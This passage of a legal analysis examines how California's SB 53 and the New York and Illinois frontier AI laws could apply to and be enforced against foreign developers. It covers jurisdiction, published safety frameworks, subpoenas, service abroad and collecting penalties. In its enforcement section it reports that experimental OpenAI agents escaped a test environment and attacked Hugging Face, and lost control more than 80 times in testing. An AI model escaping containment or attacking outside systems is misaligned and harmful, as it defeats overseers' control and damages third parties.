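Suppose a foreign developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $3 billion last year, all of it outside the United States, where it has no offices, servers or paying customers. In mid-2028, when all three laws are fully in force, it posts the model's weights on a hosting site for anyone to download free. People in California, New York and Illinois download them and run the model on their own computers.

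New York has the clearest basis for requiring a framework, because the developer has made the model available to New Yorkers and copies are operating in the state. California and Illinois would have to persuade a court to apply their laws, which don't mention a territorial link.

New York may also have the most difficulty establishing jurisdiction over a foreign developer. California and Illinois let their courts exercise jurisdiction as far as the Constitution permits, but New York's statute doesn't reach that far. It generally requires the defendant to have done business in the state or caused certain kinds of injury there, and giving software away worldwide probably isn't doing business in New York. California's broader rule may not help it much, since the California Supreme Court found no jurisdiction in *Pavlovich*, the similar case about DVD software.

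| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a large frontier developer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link to the state required for a framework | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating there | None stated |
| Must it publish a framework? | Yes on the wording, but doubtful in court | Very probably | Yes on the wording, but doubtful in court |
| Must it publish a transparency report for this model? | Arguable | Very probably | Arguable |
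| Must it register? | No such duty | Probably | Probably |
| Must it have an independent audit? | No such duty | No such duty | Only if it owes a framework |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Could the state's courts hear a claim about the framework? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

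## What foreign developers have published, and how California could enforce the law

California appears not to have used SB 53's penalty clause against any developer, American or foreign, in the law's first eleven months. The Attorney General would have to find evidence, serve papers and collect money across a border to fine a foreign developer that ignored the law, and the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

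### Safety documents from foreign developers

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't require it to mention California, so a policy a company wrote for another purpose could satisfy the law. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, just before SB 53's main duties took effect. Nine were American, and the others were Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

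The Seoul commitments explain those three policies better than SB 53 does. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and each published one months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The table also covers the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Signed the EU code at its 2025 launch | In METR's count |
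|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | No | No |
| ByteDance | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | Yes |

Mistral made the Seoul promise but isn't in METR's count. Under the EU code, developers of the most powerful models must write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. They must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Mistral could therefore comply with the code and still lack the public framework that SB 53 requires of a large frontier developer.

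In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organized by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for risks, protect their data and systems, and be more open about safety. These promises are less specific than the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. Because those results describe one finished model, they resemble SB 53's transparency report more than its framework.

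Chinese developers can evidently publish frameworks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released one in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. So Alibaba and DeepSeek would have difficulty arguing that Chinese law forbids such documents altogether, though the government could still forbid publishing particular details.

METR's count predates SB 53's main duties, so it doesn't cover what these companies published in 2026. A company without a framework isn't necessarily violating the law, because few foreign developers, if any, seem to have crossed the compute threshold. The public also can't see some kinds of compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that summaries of internal-use risk assessments are confidential, and the state's yearly reports, which start in 2027 according to Kilpatrick (2025), will be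 anonymized. The yearly reports might not reveal whether a foreign developer had sent California an incident report.

### How American developers treat the law

The leading American developers name SB 53 in their own documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for it in December 2025. OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). After a serious security incident that summer, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

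In its framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU code uses the same four categories, so a developer can prepare much of the material for both at once. Mistral could do the same at little extra cost.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without assigning them any of the tiers it had promised. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies.

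This dispute gives a foreign developer a reason to publish nothing. If SB 53 applies to the developer, California can fine it each time it departs from a framework it has published. Publishing nothing would break the publication rule but leave no framework to depart from. Publishing could also look like an admission that the law covers the developer, although the developer could avoid that by stating that it publishes voluntarily and doesn't accept California's authority.

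### Investigations and lawsuits so far

In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The office could therefore be investigating a foreign developer confidentially.

In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and this one apparently caused neither.

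Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. That could include foreign developers, but the companies Bonta named were American. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quoted him as looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

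California sued OpenAI on November 16. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses the company of endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's cover cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). OpenAI objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

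The older Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek a court order as well as penalties, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. But Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* puts the older law's penalties at only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal SB 53's maximum for one. In *Sullivan*, the California Supreme Court also refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to work in other states. The law would work best against a foreign developer that had misled Californian customers, and poorly against one whose only fault was careless testing abroad.

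### Proving compute and revenue

Suppose a private Chinese developer has a frontier model and $900 million in yearly revenue, including $12 million from subscribers in California. It has published no framework and doesn't answer the Attorney General's letters. A California court would probably have personal jurisdiction because of the subscribers, but the state would still have to prove that the developer exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds.

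The OpenAI investigation shows that California can struggle to get information even from a company headquartered in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer in Hangzhou would be under much less pressure to respond to a subpoena at all.

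DeepSeek has rejected one Italian regulator's authority and cooperated with another. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A year later, a different Italian regulator closed a consumer-protection case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false answers.

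American app stores and payment companies could supply part of the evidence, because they know how much Californians pay the developer, but they don't know its worldwide revenue or how long its chips ran in China. For a listed group such as Alibaba, an annual report shows whether it meets the revenue test, but a private company's accounts may be available only from the company, its investors or its auditor. New York's register of large developers could help if the company had filed there.

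Public estimates of training compute might be enough in a civil case, where the state only has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. If an estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations were too high by a factor of 2.2, Epoch AI's average error, the true figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26, which is still above the threshold. But some of Epoch's errors were larger, so the state would also want training records or a former employee's testimony.

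The Legislature also gave up a possible source of evidence. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but lawmakers removed them to answer opponents' concerns. Illinois's audits won't fully replace them, because a company that denies being a large developer won't hire an auditor.

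If the developer came to court to contest the facts, the judge could order it to produce its training logs and accounts. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without government approval. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), a case about a similar French law, that such bans don't automatically prevent American courts from ordering disclosure. If the developer still refused, the judge could treat the disputed facts as proven.

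### Serving papers and winning by default

California must formally deliver its complaint before the case can proceed. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending court papers abroad. China accepts papers only through its Ministry of Justice, with a Chinese translation, and the process can take many months. China can refuse a request that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security. It could also argue that a state's claim for a penalty falls outside the treaty, which covers only "civil or commercial" matters. Delivering papers in France is easier because France allows them to be sent by mail.

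In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention doesn't apply when state law lets a plaintiff serve a foreign company through its domestic subsidiary. In *Yamaha Motor Co. v. Superior Court* (2009), a California appeals court allowed service on Japan's Yamaha through its American distributor. The Attorney General could try the same approach with Alibaba, but the American company served would need a close enough business relationship with the company that trained the model.

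If the Chinese developer received the papers and ignored them, the state could ask for a default judgment. The treaty also allows a default judgment if six months have passed since the state sent its request and, despite reasonable efforts, it has received no certificate about the delivery. A defendant that defaults admits the facts properly alleged in the complaint, so the state would largely avoid having to prove the developer's compute and revenue. The state would still have to justify the amount, because Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes the penalty "dependent upon the severity of the violation". The developer could also challenge the judgment later if the court lacked jurisdiction.

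A well-advised developer would therefore be more likely to appear and contest jurisdiction than to ignore the case. Doing so would delay any ruling on whether the developer needed a framework, without requiring it to admit anything about its model.

New York's case against CoinEx, a cryptocurrency exchange run by a Hong Kong company, shows how such a dispute can end without a default judgment. CoinEx failed to comply with a subpoena from New York's Attorney General, who sued it in February 2023 for operating in the state without registering. Investigators had collected their own evidence by opening an account from a New York internet address and trading on the exchange. In June, CoinEx agreed to refund more than $1.1 million to New York customers, pay more than $600,000 in penalties and block users in the state. Because CoinEx settled, New York did not have to collect a judgment in Hong Kong.

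California could likewise use a test account to prove that a developer serves Californians. But any customer could see CoinEx's violation, whereas a subscriber can't tell how many operations went into training a model. New York could also require an unregistered exchange to stop doing business there, but SB 53 doesn't require a license, and its penalty clause doesn't let a court bar a developer from the market.

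### Collecting the money

If the Chinese developer refused to pay, the state would look for its property in California. The easiest to reach would be subscription money that an app store or payment company had collected but not yet passed on. The developer earns $12 million a year from Californians, or about $1 million a month, enough to cover one maximum penalty. It might also have a bank account, prepaid cloud services or office equipment in the state.

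Even another American state might refuse to enforce a penalty under SB 53. States must generally honor each other's court judgments, but an old exception covers penalties. In *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising* (2011), the Nevada Supreme Court refused to enforce a California judgment for civil penalties over an illegal billboard because it considered them penal. An SB 53 penalty would face the same objection because it punishes a violation and doesn't compensate anyone.

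Foreign courts usually refuse to enforce other governments' penalties for much the same reason. Chinese courts can enforce some American judgments, and a court in Wuhan enforced one from Los Angeles in 2017, but that was a private dispute over a sale of shares. A Chinese court would very probably refuse to enforce a California judgment punishing a Chinese company for not publishing a document, and a French court would probably refuse to enforce one against Mistral.

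A developer's American subsidiary doesn't owe the developer's penalty, because the law counts affiliates only when measuring revenue. A court can disregard the separation between companies if their owners ran them as one and respecting it would cause an injustice, but ordinary ownership isn't enough. If the developer owned shares in a Californian subsidiary, the state could seize those shares, but in a group like Alibaba's, the parent or a holding company is more likely to own them.

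The law is even harder to apply to a developer's business partner. A cloud company that hosts the model didn't train it. A Californian firm that fine-tunes a downloaded copy has done some training, but a small amount wouldn't bring it under the law, because the definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The state could still intercept money that the partner owed the developer, such as a share of subscription revenue.

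If a developer ignored SB 53 for a year and failed to publish a framework, three transparency reports and four quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, the state could count eight violations and seek up to $8 million. That is 1.6 percent of the revenue threshold and about 0.9 percent of the Chinese developer's revenue. Counting each day without a framework as a separate violation would raise the maximum to $365 million a year, but a court would probably reject that reading because SB 53 does not expressly set a daily penalty, as New York's law does.

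The Attorney General would probably spend years on such a case and might collect less than it cost. Suing would make more sense against a developer with a growing American business, because that developer might publish a framework to reassure customers and avoid a public dispute. The state would have almost no means of collecting from a developer with no customers or property in the United States.

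### The yearly review of the definitions

The Attorney General can't fix these problems by changing who is covered. An earlier version of SB 53 let the office adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, later amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the California Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

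The department must consider whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The stated aim of the frontier developer definition is to cover companies that are themselves at the frontier of AI development, and that of the large developer definition is to cover well-resourced ones. A Chinese or French company can fit either description, so neither aim gives the department a reason to exclude foreign companies.

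The department also has to consider whether a company can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law will cover it. The revenue test only partly allows this, because a company's tier can change in January, in the middle of a training run. The compute test is easier for the company to apply, because it plans its own runs, but much harder for outsiders.

Simplicity and outside verifiability, two more of the required factors, can conflict for foreign companies. Counting only the developer's own revenue would be simpler than tracing its affiliates, but it would exempt a small developer in a rich group. A listed group's consolidated accounts would be simple to use and easy to verify, but this approach wouldn't help with DeepSeek and High-Flyer, which share a founder but not a listed parent. The department could recommend that developers disclose their owners and revenue to the state,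 as New York partly requires. That would make the test easier to apply to private foreign companies if they filed.

A federal law could matter more than any of these factors. The department must recommend aligning with a definition in federal law or regulation as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress limited its definition to developers that serve American users, the department would have to consider recommending the same limit for California.

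The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, through a form with a field for each of the three definitions and one for optional input. The form had no question about location, though a foreign developer or its critics could have raised the subject. In May, while the comment period was still open, the department's page displayed no submissions or findings. Under the privacy notice, the department can publish comments with the commenters' names, so the public may eventually learn whether any foreign developer commented.

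In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long report on implementing SB 53. Its lead writer was Scott Singer, who also helped write the Governor's working-group report. The Carnegie summary lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also points out that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm "within their borders". That suggests a possible basis for covering foreign developers, since a government can have a strong interest in harm at home wherever the developer is. But the summary doesn't propose a territorial test for SB 53, and a rule based on harm would fit incident reports better than frameworks, which developers must publish before anything goes wrong.

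Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Lawmakers could use that bill or a separate amendment to specify which foreign developers SB 53 covers. They could also require those developers to appoint an agent in California to receive legal papers. That would make service much easier, but the state would still need to find assets from which to collect a fine.
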